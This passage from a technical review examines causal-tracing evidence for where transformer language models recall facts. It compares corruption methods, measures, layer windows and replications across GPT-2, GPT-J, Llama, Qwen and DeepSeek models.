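The restored information is still in the residual stream, and attention heads at "is", "in" and "downtown" can still read it. The MLPs at those tokens also work normally. Only the MLPs at "le" can no longer respond to the clean state. This measures the part of the effect that travels along paths avoiding these MLPs, known in mediation analysis as a path-specific effect.

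Meng and colleagues repeated this for every layer and compared the average indirect effects with those of the ordinary restored runs. Hidden states from the lowest layers lost their effect when the MLPs could not respond, while states from higher layers kept nearly all of it. When they severed the attention modules at the same token instead, they found no comparable gap. Their diagram labels the low layers "input", the middle layers "mapping" and the higher layers "output".

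The comparison points to the MLPs in the middle layers. A clean state from a higher layer restores the answer even if all the MLPs above it return corrupted outputs, so it must already contain what the later tokens need. A clean state from a low layer restores the answer only if the MLPs above it can respond to it. The MLPs in the upper layers make little difference, so MLPs somewhere in the middle layers turn a vector that is of little use to the later tokens into one that is sufficient to raise the answer's probability.

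This result is stronger than those from the windows. If the state in the low layers already contained the city in a form that attention could pass on, freezing the MLPs would have little effect. The result also supports the claim about position, because the MLPs at the other tokens were not frozen and still did not compensate for the loss.

Two features of the test call for some caution. First, the gap has to close toward the top of the model, because no MLP is left to sever after the last layer, while a state restored near the bottom has more than 40 corrupted MLP outputs added to it. Second, these outputs withhold the right information and also add contributions computed for a garbled name, which may interfere with the clean state and could cause part of the loss in the lowest layers. The attention test is a useful control here, since it freezes the same number of outputs and produces no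 similar gap.

The control also has a weakness. Attention at "le" can read only "The", "Space", "Need" and "le" itself. In the restored run the first three are still noisy, so attention at "le" brings in mostly damaged information even when it isn't severed, and replacing its outputs with the corrupted ones can't change much. In the clean run, attention at "le" may have been essential in lower layers for combining the parts of the name, but the restored state already includes the result. The missing gap therefore shows that attention at this token adds little once the state is clean, but it is weaker evidence of how much attention contributed to making that state.

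Choe and colleagues criticise the test on related grounds. They repeated it on their 100 prompts and also severed each type of module only in the layers where they had found its effects to be most concentrated. In GPT-2 XL, severing the MLPs in this way reduced the average indirect effect by 69.52%, while severing the attention modules reduced it by 31.32%. The MLPs matter more by this measure, but the effect of attention is not negligible. Choe and colleagues argue that severing understates the role of attention because information can take another route when one attention path is closed. An MLP works on each token separately, so severing it interrupts the computation directly. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up to the original paper, reports a similar large gap for severed MLPs in GPT-J.

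Severing the MLPs gives good evidence that the middle MLPs at the last subject token compute something the answer depends on, but it doesn't show what they compute. They might look up the city, or they might only finish recognizing the name and leave a later attention head to retrieve Seattle. In both cases, restoring a state from a low layer would not recover the answer without the MLPs, while restoring one from a higher layer would.

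### The localized factual association hypothesis

Meng and colleagues proposed the localized factual association hypothesis to explain these results. Under this hypothesis, each MLP in the middle layers receives a vector that encodes the subject and returns properties of the subject that the model has memorised. Their outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention in the upper layers then copies the sum to the last token of the prompt.

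According to the hypothesis, MLP modules in the middle layers store facts, and the model retrieves a fact while processing the last token of its subject. Meng and colleagues note that this agrees with Geva and colleagues' key-value account, in which MLPs hold knowledge, and with Elhage and colleagues' finding that attention copies information between tokens.

On average, the traces support the claim about position well. Restoring one state at the last subject token recovers nearly half of the total effect, and the severing experiments show that other MLPs do not make up for the loss of those at this token. The exceptions show that the claim does not hold for every fact. To cover "Windows Media Player", it would have to refer to the token at which the model has processed enough of the name.

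The claim about the middle layers also holds for the average, but only roughly, because the windows are wide. Individual facts also vary, so the average may not show where to find a particular fact. In GPT-J, for example, Hase and colleagues found that many of 652 traced facts had their strongest effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range researchers had chosen for editing based on the averages.

The window results and the severing test support the view that MLPs compute something necessary for the restored answer. The hypothesis that the facts are stored in the weights of these MLPs is a stronger claim, and no trace can test it because all the runs use the same weights.

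The hypothesis also goes beyond the traces in claiming that the MLPs recall several properties of the subject. Each trace measures the probability of a single object, such as "Seattle", and not of the tower's height or the year it opened. The causal mask gives an indirect argument for several properties, since a model that looks up facts at "le" can't use the later words that show which fact is needed. But this argument assumes that the lookup happens at "le", which is still in question.

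The copying step has similar support. Attention has to carry some information from the subject to the last token, and the strong effect around layer 32 shows where much of it arrives. But Meng and colleagues measured the early and late sites in separate runs. They did not restore the early site while blocking attention at the late site, which would have tested whether the early site's effect depends on that attention. The traces also do not show whether attention copies a finished answer or selects and transforms something less specific.

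Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle-layer MLPs could store any given fact equally well. They base this on Zhao and colleagues (2021), who found that changing the order of transformer layers has little effect on behaviour. If the layers are interchangeable and their outputs add up, it should not matter which of them supplies a fact.

This conjecture has the least evidence behind it. A model's tolerance for a different order of layers is weak evidence about where it stores a particular fact about a tower. The traces don't favour the conjecture either. Restoring a single MLP output had almost no effect, which suggests that recall normally involves several layers together. Still, one layer might be able to hold the complete fact if someone put it there, even if training had spread it over many, because the traces only show where the model's existing computation has its effects.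 To test this, Meng and colleagues developed ROME, which writes a new fact into the weights of a single MLP.

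## How the result depends on the way it is measured

The early-site result in GPT-2 XL depends on how Meng and colleagues measured it. They damaged the subject with Gaussian noise, measured recovery as a gain in probability, restored MLP outputs ten layers at a time, and averaged over facts that the model got right. Each of these choices has an alternative, and some alternatives shrink the early-site peak considerably.

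### Other kinds of noise

Meng and colleagues made the first of these checks. Noise at a third of the usual strength did too little damage. They also tried two other kinds of noise. One drew each entry uniformly from the range $-3\sigma$ to $3\sigma$, which gives a standard deviation of about $1.7\sigma$. The other used a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real token embeddings, so the noise was strongest in the directions in which embeddings differ most. Both produced smaller effects than the standard noise, but the effects were still large enough for tracing, and Meng and colleagues describe the method as robust to the noise configuration.

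The matched noise has about the same total variance as the noise that was too weak, so the damage seems to depend on the noise's direction as well as its size. But the matched noise also shifts every embedding by a constant, which may contribute to the damage. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the method is highly sensitive to the noise level, because the model can still produce the correct completion when the noise is slightly weaker than the standard.

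In the standard setup, the last subject token is also the last token with noise on it, so its state might matter only because it lies on the border between noisy and clean input tokens. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", this token is "le". To test this explanation, Meng and colleagues also added noise to the next token, "is". The effects became somewhat weaker, which they attributed to the model losing part of the relation. But the effects remained concentrated at the last subject token, and the MLP outputs there still had a pronounced effect. This rules out the border as the main explanation.

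### Another subject in place of noise

All these variants give the model starting vectors that no real text would produce. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token replacement, which avoids this problem. From the data of Meng and colleagues, they built 145 pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens but different answers. For example, they paired "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", where the answer is Kyoto. The second prompt replaces the noisy one, and the test is whether activations from the first make "Paris" more likely. They also ran each pair in the opposite direction.

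Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time. They found the familiar peak at around layer 16 when they corrupted the prompt with noise, but it did not stand out when they used token replacement. Across windows of different widths, the highest value was two to five times higher with noise, and this gap appeared whether they measured probability or logit difference. They found the same contrast in GPT-2 Large.

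The comparison is fair because both methods ran on the same prompts. These prompts are easier than the original sample. The correct answer has an average probability of 49.0% in the clean run, compared with 27.0% for Meng and colleagues. That may change the size of the peak, but it cannot explain why the two methods disagree on the same facts.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms because such inputs did not occur in training. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which the smallest GPT-2 has to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads at the end of the sentence copy the name they attend to, and in clean runs they give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads behaved as usual with the two names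 exchanged. When they added noise to that token instead, the heads divided their attention almost evenly between the names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring an earlier group of heads, which normally steer the copying heads, recovered all of the logit difference after token replacement but only about half after noise.

This shows that noise can do more than remove information. It does not show that noise exaggerates the early site, because noise made a restoration less effective in this task but produced the higher peak in factual recall. In a further counterexample, Zhang and Nanda found that token replacement produced the sharper MLP peak for addition and subtraction in GPT-J, by a factor of up to four, while the two methods nearly agreed for multiplication. They write that noise could conceivably lead to illusory results, but explicitly do not claim that the factual recall results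 are illusory or overly inflated.

Part of the gap may have a simpler cause, which is how far the corrupted run is from the right answer. The logit difference between the correct answer $o$ and a wrong answer $o'$ is

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(o) - \text{logit}(o')$$

and Zhang and Nanda normalise its recovery in the same way as an indirect effect:

$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{restored}} - \text{LD}_*}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_*}$$

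In their clean runs, the logit difference averages 6.85. With token replacement, the wrong answer is the correct one for the other prompt in the pair, and since each pair runs in both directions, the corrupted runs average −6.85. The gap between clean and corrupted runs is therefore 13.7. If noise leaves the logits for "Paris" and "Kyoto" roughly equal, the gap is only about 6.85, and the same shift in logits is twice as large a fraction of it. This could explain a factor of two, but not a factor of five.

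The change in probability also depends on the starting logit difference. At a difference of −6.85, "Kyoto" is about 940 times as likely as "Paris". If restoring a window of MLP outputs adds 4 to the difference, "Kyoto" is still 17 times as likely, and the probability of "Paris" barely changes. If the two had started out equally likely, the same increase would make "Paris" 55 times as likely as "Kyoto".

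The methods also differ in that token replacement preserves the features the two subjects share, while noise removes them. The Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji, for example, are both famous buildings in large cities. An MLP that adds "famous building" to the residual stream does so in both runs, so restoring its output has little effect. With noise, restoring that output can raise the probability of "Paris" without contributing anything specific to the Eiffel Tower. If this is right, token replacement comes closer to testing recall of the individual fact, and its weaker peak is the more relevant one. But it is also a harder test, because the restored outputs must outweigh a complete and consistent representation of another building.

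Heimersheim and Nanda share Zhang and Nanda's preference for token replacement, and noted in 2024 that researchers had not used noise much recently. Park and Jo still used it in 2026, however. Noise needs no matching prompt, so it works for any fact.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a third form of corruption. In their account, changing an activation can harm a prediction by deleting information the model needs or by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. To minimize spoofing, they replace the embeddings of the subject tokens with a constant vector, trained so that the model does as well as possible once the component under study is restored. Because the vector is the same for every prompt, it contains no information about the particular subject, whereas a noisy embedding still contains some.

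On the test prompts for GPT-2 XL, the correct answer had an average probability of 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the learned constant. The constant also produced sharper traces. At the last token of the prompt, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while the best five-layer window recovered 20.2% with noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant. This suggests that noise spreads small effects over layers that contribute little.

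Those figures concern the late site, but Li and Janson also report a result that bears on the early site. When they restored windows of nine attention layers at all the subject tokens, the effects with noise were slightly positive from layer 0 to layer 30, whereas the effects with the learned constant were strong in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30. If attention has to assemble the name before the MLPs can use it, its effects should be strong in the lowest layers. The original traces of GPT-2 XL hardly showed this role for attention.

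### Probability or logit difference

The choice of measure mainly affects how far the last subject token stands out from the rest of the subject. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every token, again in windows of five layers. They added up the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the same sum for the middle subject tokens ("Space" and "Need" in "The Space Needle"). A ratio above 1 means the last token has the larger total effect.

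| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token clearly has the largest effect when the effect is measured by probability. With logit difference, its lead is small under token replacement, and the middle tokens have a larger effect under noise. Zhang and Nanda found the same tendency for other window widths and in GPT-J.

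The reason is probably that probability exaggerates the contrast between strong and moderate effects when the answer starts out unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Seattle" has a probability of 0.1% in the corrupted run. Restoring a window at "le" adds 4 to its logit, and restoring one at "Need" adds 2. The probability gains are 5.1 and 0.6 percentage points, so the first effect is eight times as large in probability but only twice as large in logits. A middle token like "Need" therefore seems unimportant when the effect is measured in probability.

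The better scale depends on the question. Probability describes what the model will output, so a contribution that leaves the answer at 0.7% has not restored the prediction. Logits are better for identifying which parts of the model contribute to the answer, because contributions add up in the residual stream before the softmax converts the result into probabilities.

Another drawback of probability is that it cannot fall below zero. In the task with John and Mary, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03 after token replacement, so no attention head could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda therefore missed one head known to work against the correct answer when they measured probability, but found it when they measured logit difference. The same limit applies to facts. Restoring "Electric" in "Mitsubishi Electric" made "Tokyo" less likely, and Meng and colleagues could see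 this because "Tokyo" still had some probability after noise was added.

The logit difference compares the right answer with a wrong one, and the choice of wrong answer affects what it measures. With Paris and Kyoto, anything that favours cities in general raises both logits and cancels out. Corrupting a prompt with noise does not supply a wrong answer, so Zhang and Nanda used the one from the paired prompt. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses the false objects in CounterFact. One example compares "Virginia" with "Milan" as the location of Virginia State Route 33. A hidden state that conveyed only that the road is American would improve this score, so a wrong answer very different from the right one makes the measure less specific to the fact.

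The table also supports the importance of the last subject token. By either measure, the ratio is higher with token replacement than with noise, so token replacement makes the last subject token stand out more from the tokens before it, even though it flattens the peak across layers. However, the sums cover all layers, including the lowest ones, where large effects have little to do with facts.

### Single layers, windows and the first MLP

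To find out how much the use of windows contributes to the peak, Zhang and Nanda restored each MLP at the last subject token on its own and added up the effects of neighbouring layers. If the layers acted independently, the sum for layers 14 to 18 would equal the effect of restoring all five together. With the original settings, which corrupt the input with noise and measure probability, the joint effect at the peak was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for windows of five and 1.59 times for windows of ten. In their other combinations of corruption, measure and width, joint restoration typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum. Single layers showed a weak peak in the middle of the model or none.

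One explanation is that the extra height is an artefact of the intervention. When only layer 15 is restored, the MLPs above it still add outputs that reflect the garbled name, and these can counteract layer 15's contribution. Restoring a window of layers replaces those outputs too, so the measured effect includes the benefit of removing interference that would not exist in a clean run.

The other explanation is that the layers work together. A group of MLPs may give the correct answer a large boost that no single MLP can, for example because each builds on the output of the one before. In that case, tracing single layers misses the computation, and tracing a window of layers gives the more accurate result. Zhang and Nanda propose both explanations, but their comparison cannot distinguish between them, since both predict a joint effect larger than the sum of the single-layer effects.

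When the measure is probability, the softmax accounts for some of the amount by which joint effects exceed the sums of individual effects, but not all of it, because joint effects also tend to exceed the sums when the measure is logit difference.

Restoring single hidden states also reveals the early site, so the site does not depend entirely on windows. The direct comparison between MLPs and attention at that token does depend on them, and Park and Jo still restored windows in 2026 because single layers have so little effect. Li and Janson's learned constant partly removes the need for windows. With it, they restored attention layers one at a time at the last token of the prompt, and layers 30, 32 and 34 each had an effect above 8%. The layers between them had much smaller effects, so a group of adjacent layers is not always the natural unit.

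Single layers usually have little effect, but the first MLP is an exception. Plots for GPT-2 models often show high values at the earliest layers, which Zhang and Nanda attribute to the first MLP because it strongly influences the output whatever the task. In their plots with windows of five layers, the values at layers 0, 1 and 2 are all high because all three windows include this MLP.

The first MLP probably shows a large effect because it sits directly above the starting vectors. The vector at "le" then contains little besides the token itself and what one layer of attention has added. Restoring the MLP's clean output therefore gives later layers a second, undamaged source of information about which token this is, even though the noise in the starting vector remains. This helps with any task that depends on the corrupted token, so a high value at layer 0 is weak evidence about where the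 model recalls facts. Anyone who picks the layer with the largest MLP effect may end up with the first MLP instead of the early site.

### Different wordings of the same fact

If causal tracing identified where a model stores a fact, rewording the prompt should not change the location it finds. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-2 XL in one of the case studies demonstrating *KnowledgeDebugger*, a graphical tool for inspecting and editing language models.

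| Prompt | Answer | Traced layer |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | Seattle | 14 |

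The first and third prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so the causal mask makes the clean hidden states within the name identical at every layer. Anything the model recalls there is therefore recalled in the same layers for both prompts. Yet the trace peaks at layer 16 for one prompt and layer 20 for the other. Assuming that both peaks lie within the name, the difference must come from how the later tokens use the restored state, or possibly from different draws of noise. The layer at which an effect peaks thus depends partly on the rest of the sentence, and not only on where the model retrieves the fact.

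Benz and colleagues also looked at which tokens the model would favour if it predicted directly from its intermediate states. For the first two Space Needle prompts, "Seattle" was already among the top ten at layers 3 and 2, long before the traced layers. They attribute this to an association between "downtown" and "Seattle", because the effect disappeared in the third prompt, where "downtown" comes early and the sentence ends in "of". The trace still pointed to layer 14.

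Six prompts about two landmarks are too few to show how much traces vary in general. Benz and colleagues report similar patterns for further facts but did not test a systematic sample, which they say firm conclusions would need. They describe the results as falling in a similar region of the model, without settling on one layer. All six results lie between layers 12 and 20, a narrower range than the ten layers of a standard window, but their trace of "Elon Musk was born in" points to layer 7. The variation is mainly a problem for selecting a single layer, for instance to edit it. Hase and colleagues found that the peak also varies from fact to fact.

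### Recall, heuristics and guesses

The choice of prompts also matters because a model can give the right answer without knowing the fact. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, sorted predictions by how the model probably arrived at them and traced each kind separately.

They counted a prediction as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the same question, and as guesswork if it made the top three for only one. To separate memory from shortcuts, they estimated how well known each subject is from its Wikipedia page views, and looked for three kinds of shortcut. The answer might repeat part of the subject's name, it might follow from the apparent origin of a person's name, or the model might give it even when the prompt replaces the subject's name with "he", "she" or "it".

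Saynova and colleagues counted a prediction as exact recall only if it was confident, correct, about a well-known subject and free of detectable shortcuts. For heuristic predictions, they used prompts about invented subjects, about which the model cannot have memorised anything. They also collected ordinary sentences from Wikipedia in which the next word is not a fact. The table describes the normalised traces for GPT-2 XL, with 1,000 prompts of each kind.

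| Kind of prediction | Example | What the trace shows |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": Singapore | A clear peak for middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token |
| Heuristic | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of": Japan | No decisive token, but more effect at the last subject token than in ordinary text |
| Guesswork | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in": Russia (it is from Berlin) | Late layers at the last token of the prompt decisive |
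| Ordinary text | "Nara also enjoyed success in": the | Late layers at the last token decisive, no critical role for MLPs at the last subject token |

Only exact recall produced a clear early MLP peak. This supports Meng and colleagues' interpretation, because the peak appears where the model has most probably stored the fact and is missing where it has no stored fact to retrieve. Saynova and colleagues reached the same conclusions for two Llama 2 models.

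They then mixed roughly equal numbers of exact recall, heuristics and guesses. The average again showed the early MLP peak, although two thirds of the prompts were heuristics and guesses, which do not clearly show it on their own. An average trace can therefore suggest a mechanism that applies to only a minority of the sample. The distortion was greater without normalisation, probably because exact recall tends to come with higher probabilities, which can fall and recover by larger amounts. Normalising the results so that every prompt counted equally weakened the peak at the last subject token.

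CounterFact may contain such a mixture. Of the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, Saynova and colleagues found 510 that the model could have answered with a shortcut. They classed about 478 as likely exact recall, but could not check these for guesswork because the dataset has only one prompt per fact. Some prompts give the answer away, such as those ending in "professionally plays the sport of ice", where the next word is "hockey" whoever the subject is. Because the model wrote part of each prompt, eight contain a "not" that reverses their meaning. One reads "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of", with "medicine" listed as the correct answer. For 22 prompts, adding noise to the subject made the answer more likely.

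The audit shows only that the model could have used a shortcut in these cases. It may well recall where a person with an Italian name comes from rather than guess from the name, so Saynova and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the original results come from a mixture.

The separate traces also rest on fewer independent cases than the number of prompts suggests, because the 1,322 exact recall prompts for GPT-2 XL cover only 191 different facts, each worded in several ways. The traces in the table come from the most probable predictions. Among the least probable predictions, the last token of the prompt had larger effects, so some of the contrast between recall and guesswork may reflect the model's confidence.

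The exact recall prompts use well-known names, while the heuristic prompts use invented ones, so the two sets differ in more than whether the model has stored the fact. If the middle MLPs only recognised familiar names, the early peak would still appear for Thomas Ong and be missing for Hirashima Hideyoshi. Separating the kinds of prediction therefore strengthens the evidence that the early site is linked to knowledge of the subject, but it doesn't show that the MLPs there retrieve the answer.

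A single prompt's trace gives some evidence, but not proof, of the kind of prediction the model is making. Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify the kind of prediction from the trace. For GPT-2 XL, it was right about 72% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Of 250 exact recall prompts, it classified 180 correctly and 52 as heuristics.

### What holds across these choices

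The importance of the last subject token is the most robust part of the result. It persists with different kinds of noise and with an extra damaged token. With token replacement, the last subject token has a larger total effect than the middle ones by both measures. With noise and logit difference, however, the middle tokens have the larger total effect. The size of the difference depends heavily on the measure, so a heat map of probabilities is poor evidence that the earlier subject tokens hardly matter.

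The role of the middle MLPs is less certain. Their peak is high when noise corrupts the input and a window of layers is restored, much lower when tokens are replaced instead, and weak or absent when only a single layer is restored. The severing experiment supports their role without relying on windows of MLP outputs, but Meng and colleagues ran it only with noise. The exact layer of the peak changes even with the wording of the prompt.

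The most useful experiment would replace the subject, as Zhang and Nanda did, and also separate exact recall from guesses. Zhang and Nanda did not make that separation, and Saynova and colleagues made it with the original noise, measure and windows. A clear MLP peak for exact recall under token replacement would be much stronger evidence for the early site than either study provides.

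## Replications in other GPT, Llama and Qwen models

Most of the evidence so far comes from GPT-2 XL. If its early site reflects how transformers in general recall facts, it should also appear in models of other sizes and designs. Later traces mostly confirm that the subject tokens matter in the lower layers. Results are less consistent on whether MLPs or attention matter more there, and the main dispute is about the Qwen models.

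### Smaller GPT-2 models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX

Meng and colleagues ran the first checks themselves, on GPT-2 Medium (334 million parameters, 24 layers) and GPT-2 Large (774 million, 36 layers). They also traced GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX (20 billion, 44 layers), both from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models. All four models showed the same two sites, with large MLP effects at the last subject token, but the effects peaked at different layers in different models.

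The EleutherAI models were traced on the GPT-2 XL prompts, excluding those for which the larger model would have predicted a different word. This makes the traces easy to compare, because the models complete nearly the same facts, but it also limits the sample to facts that a model with 1.5 billion parameters can recall. The GPT-NeoX trace therefore doesn't cover rarer facts that only the larger model has learned.

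Attention in the first few layers at the last subject token has a clearer effect in the EleutherAI models than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggest two explanations. The attention weights may store more of the facts in these models, or a model with fewer layers may have to gather the subject's name in one or two layers rather than over several. The second explanation fits GPT-J, with 28 layers, better than GPT-NeoX, which has nearly as many layers as GPT-2 XL. The number of layers alone can't explain the effect, because Choe and colleagues later found no clear attention effect at this token in GPT-2 Small (12 layers) and Medium (24 layers) but did find one in GPT-2 Large (36 layers).

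GPT-NeoX differs from the GPT-2 models in two other ways. Its attention modules with strong effects are in earlier layers, and restoring a hidden state at a subject token before the last one makes the answer less likely on average, whereas it has little effect in the GPT-2 models. If one part of a name is clean and the rest is noisy, the clean part may point the larger model to a different subject, as "Electric" seems to do for "Mitsubishi Electric" in GPT-2 XL.

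### Severing attention in GPT-J

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, which introduced the editing method MEMIT, examines the early attention effect more closely by tracing GPT-J on 501 facts that the model predicted correctly, with the standard noise and ten-layer windows. Restoring attention outputs in the lowest layers at the last subject token had a strong effect, which the paper attributes to the model recognising the separate tokens as one name.

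They then repeated the severing test, restoring a hidden state while holding one type of module at its corrupted outputs. Severing the MLPs greatly reduced the effect of restoring hidden states in the lower layers, and this reduction shrank after layer 8. Severing attention did not change the effect. They concluded that attention at this token is not an important mediator of recall, and they chose to edit the MLPs in layers 3 to 8.

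A single mechanism can produce both attention results, even though they look contradictory. Attention in the lowest layers may copy "Space" and "Need" to the position of "le", where the MLPs above use the full name. Restoring the attention outputs would then put the name into the corrupted run, and the MLPs could use it to recover the answer. In the severing test, a hidden state restored above those layers would already contain the name, so freezing attention would change little, as in GPT-2 XL.

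The severing result is therefore compatible with early attention being essential in the clean run. In MEMIT's account of recall, early attention is necessary because it gathers the subject's name, which the MLPs in the critical layers use to look up and add stored information about the subject. Attention at later tokens then reads the result.

### How far up the network the effects lie

Models differ in depth, so layer positions are easier to compare as a share of all layers. Meng and colleagues give exact peak layers only for GPT-2 XL. Two later studies give figures for newer models, though neither measures quite the same thing.

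In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 CounterFact prompts each. They ran each clean prompt and froze the hidden states of the subject tokens from a chosen layer on. The lowest layer at which the model still answered correctly after freezing averaged 4.61 of 32 in Llama and 7.97 of 36 in Qwen, although some facts needed 15 or 20 layers.

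This test adds no noise, so it avoids the main objection to the original method. It finds the first layer whose state is enough to preserve the answer, which one would expect to be lower than the layer with the largest effect. Later tokens can also still attend to the subject's states below the chosen layer. When Hochman and colleagues replaced those lower states with another subject's, the fixed state alone preserved the answer in only about 56% of cases in Llama and 44% in Qwen.

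*The Quantum Sieve Tracer* (2026) reports a single layer for each of two small models, as a preliminary to a different kind of analysis. It identifies each layer from a sharp rise in the recovery curve, so its figures are weaker evidence than a peak averaged over many facts.

The table divides each stated layer number by the model's total number of layers. Counting layers from 0 rather than 1 changes the result by two to six percentage points.

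| Model | What the figure describes | Layer | Share of depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Largest effect of one hidden state | 15 of 48 | 31% | Meng and colleagues |
| GPT-2 XL | Largest effect of ten MLP outputs | 17 of 48 | 35% | Meng and colleagues |
| GPT-J | Large gap after severing MLPs | 3–8 of 28 | 11–29% | *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* |
| GPT-NeoX | MLP layers chosen for editing | 6–10 of 44 | 14–23% | *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* |
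| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Concentration of the attention effect | 4 of 28 | 14% | Choe and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Steepest rise in recovery | 7 of 28 | 25% | *The Quantum Sieve Tracer* |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sharp rise in recovery | 9 of 16 | 56% | *The Quantum Sieve Tracer* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | First sufficient subject state (mean) | 4.61 of 32 | 14% | Hochman and colleagues |
| Qwen3 8B | First sufficient subject state (mean) | 7.97 of 36 | 22% | Hochman and colleagues |

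Every figure except the one for Llama 3.2 1B lies in the lowest 40% of the network. The layers that Meng and colleagues call "middle" are about a third of the way up GPT-2 XL, and the corresponding layers in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX are even lower. "Early to middle" would describe their location better.

Small differences between the rows mean little, because the measures differ and the peak moves even within one model. When Benz and colleagues reworded the Eiffel Tower fact, the traced layer in GPT-2 XL varied between 25% and 42% of the depth.

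A model may also be able to process the same fact at more than one depth. Hochman and colleagues searched for a second set of layers that could turn the subject's starting vectors into a state sufficient for the answer, while the layers they skipped received another subject's activations. They found such a set for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These sets ended much higher, on average at layer 13.93 in Llama and 18.06 in Qwen. A peak in a trace therefore probably marks where a computation usually happens rather than the only place it can happen, though it is unclear whether the models ever use the alternative layers without intervention.

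### Three tests on seventeen models

In 2025, Choe and colleagues made the widest comparison so far, covering 17 models that range from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to models with 14 billion. They tested five GPT models, three Llama models from Meta, five Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba and four models from DeepSeek. The DeepSeek models use the Qwen and Llama architectures, because the company made them by training existing models from those families to imitate its reasoning model R1.

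Choe and colleagues tested each model in three ways at the last subject token, using 100 CounterFact sentences that the model completed correctly. The first test was ordinary restoration with noise. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, the early MLP layers had raised effects, as in the original study. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model derived from it, the early attention layers had raised effects instead. Choe and colleagues concluded that Qwen models rely more on attention than on MLPs to recall facts. In their appendix, which covers all the model sizes, they describe the restoration results more cautiously, writing that both modules contribute in the early layers of the Qwen family.

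The second test was severing. To decide which layers to sever, Choe and colleagues measured how unevenly the effects were distributed, using the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2L\sum_i x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the normalised effect at layer $i$, and $L$ is the number of layers. The coefficient is 0 if all layers have the same effect, and 27/28, or about 0.96, if a single layer out of 28 accounts for the whole effect. In the two small Qwen-based models, the attention effect was highly concentrated in the fourth layer, while the effects in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B were spread more evenly. Choe and colleagues then severed each module only in the layers where its effect was most concentrated.

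| Model | Drop in effect, MLPs severed | Drop in effect, attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 69.52% | 31.32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.40% | 10.82% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 83.55% | 8.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.60% | −0.14% |

In Qwen, severing the attention layers with the strongest effects hardly changes the result, while severing the MLPs removes most of the effect. This is the opposite of the restoration result. The test also doesn't distinguish Qwen from Llama, which has almost the same profile. Severing attention has its largest effect in GPT-2 XL, the standard example of a model that recalls facts with its MLPs.

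In the third test, knockout, Choe and colleagues set the outputs of one type of module to zero at the last subject token, five layers at a time, without noise or restoration. They collected the model's 50 most likely output tokens and counted how many were related to the subject. To get a list of related words, they retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject and removed common words and fragments. A token counted as related if a separate language model gave it a similarity of at least 0.7 to a word on the list. By this standard, "computer" matches "laptop" (0.71), but "movie" does not match "cinema" (0.68).

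Knocking out early MLPs greatly reduced the share of related tokens in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B. In the two small Qwen-based models, knocking out early attention also reduced the share substantially. Choe and colleagues consider this the more reliable test of attention and think it confirms the restoration result.

### Why the tests disagree

Choe and colleagues attribute the weak severing result to other routes that stay open when one attention layer is blocked. Such routes are plausible in a clean run, but in the severing test the other subject tokens are still noisy, so routes from them would carry little clean information. A simpler explanation, as in GPT-J, is that the restored state already contains whatever attention had contributed.

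Restoration tests whether a module's clean outputs are enough to bring the answer back in a damaged run. Severing tests whether the module still has to respond after a clean state is in place, and knockout tests whether the model needs the module in an otherwise undamaged run. If early attention assembles the name and the MLPs then process it, attention should have a large effect in restoration and knockout but a small one in severing. Qwen2.5-1.5B shows this pattern, so its results can be explained without assuming that attention stores any facts.

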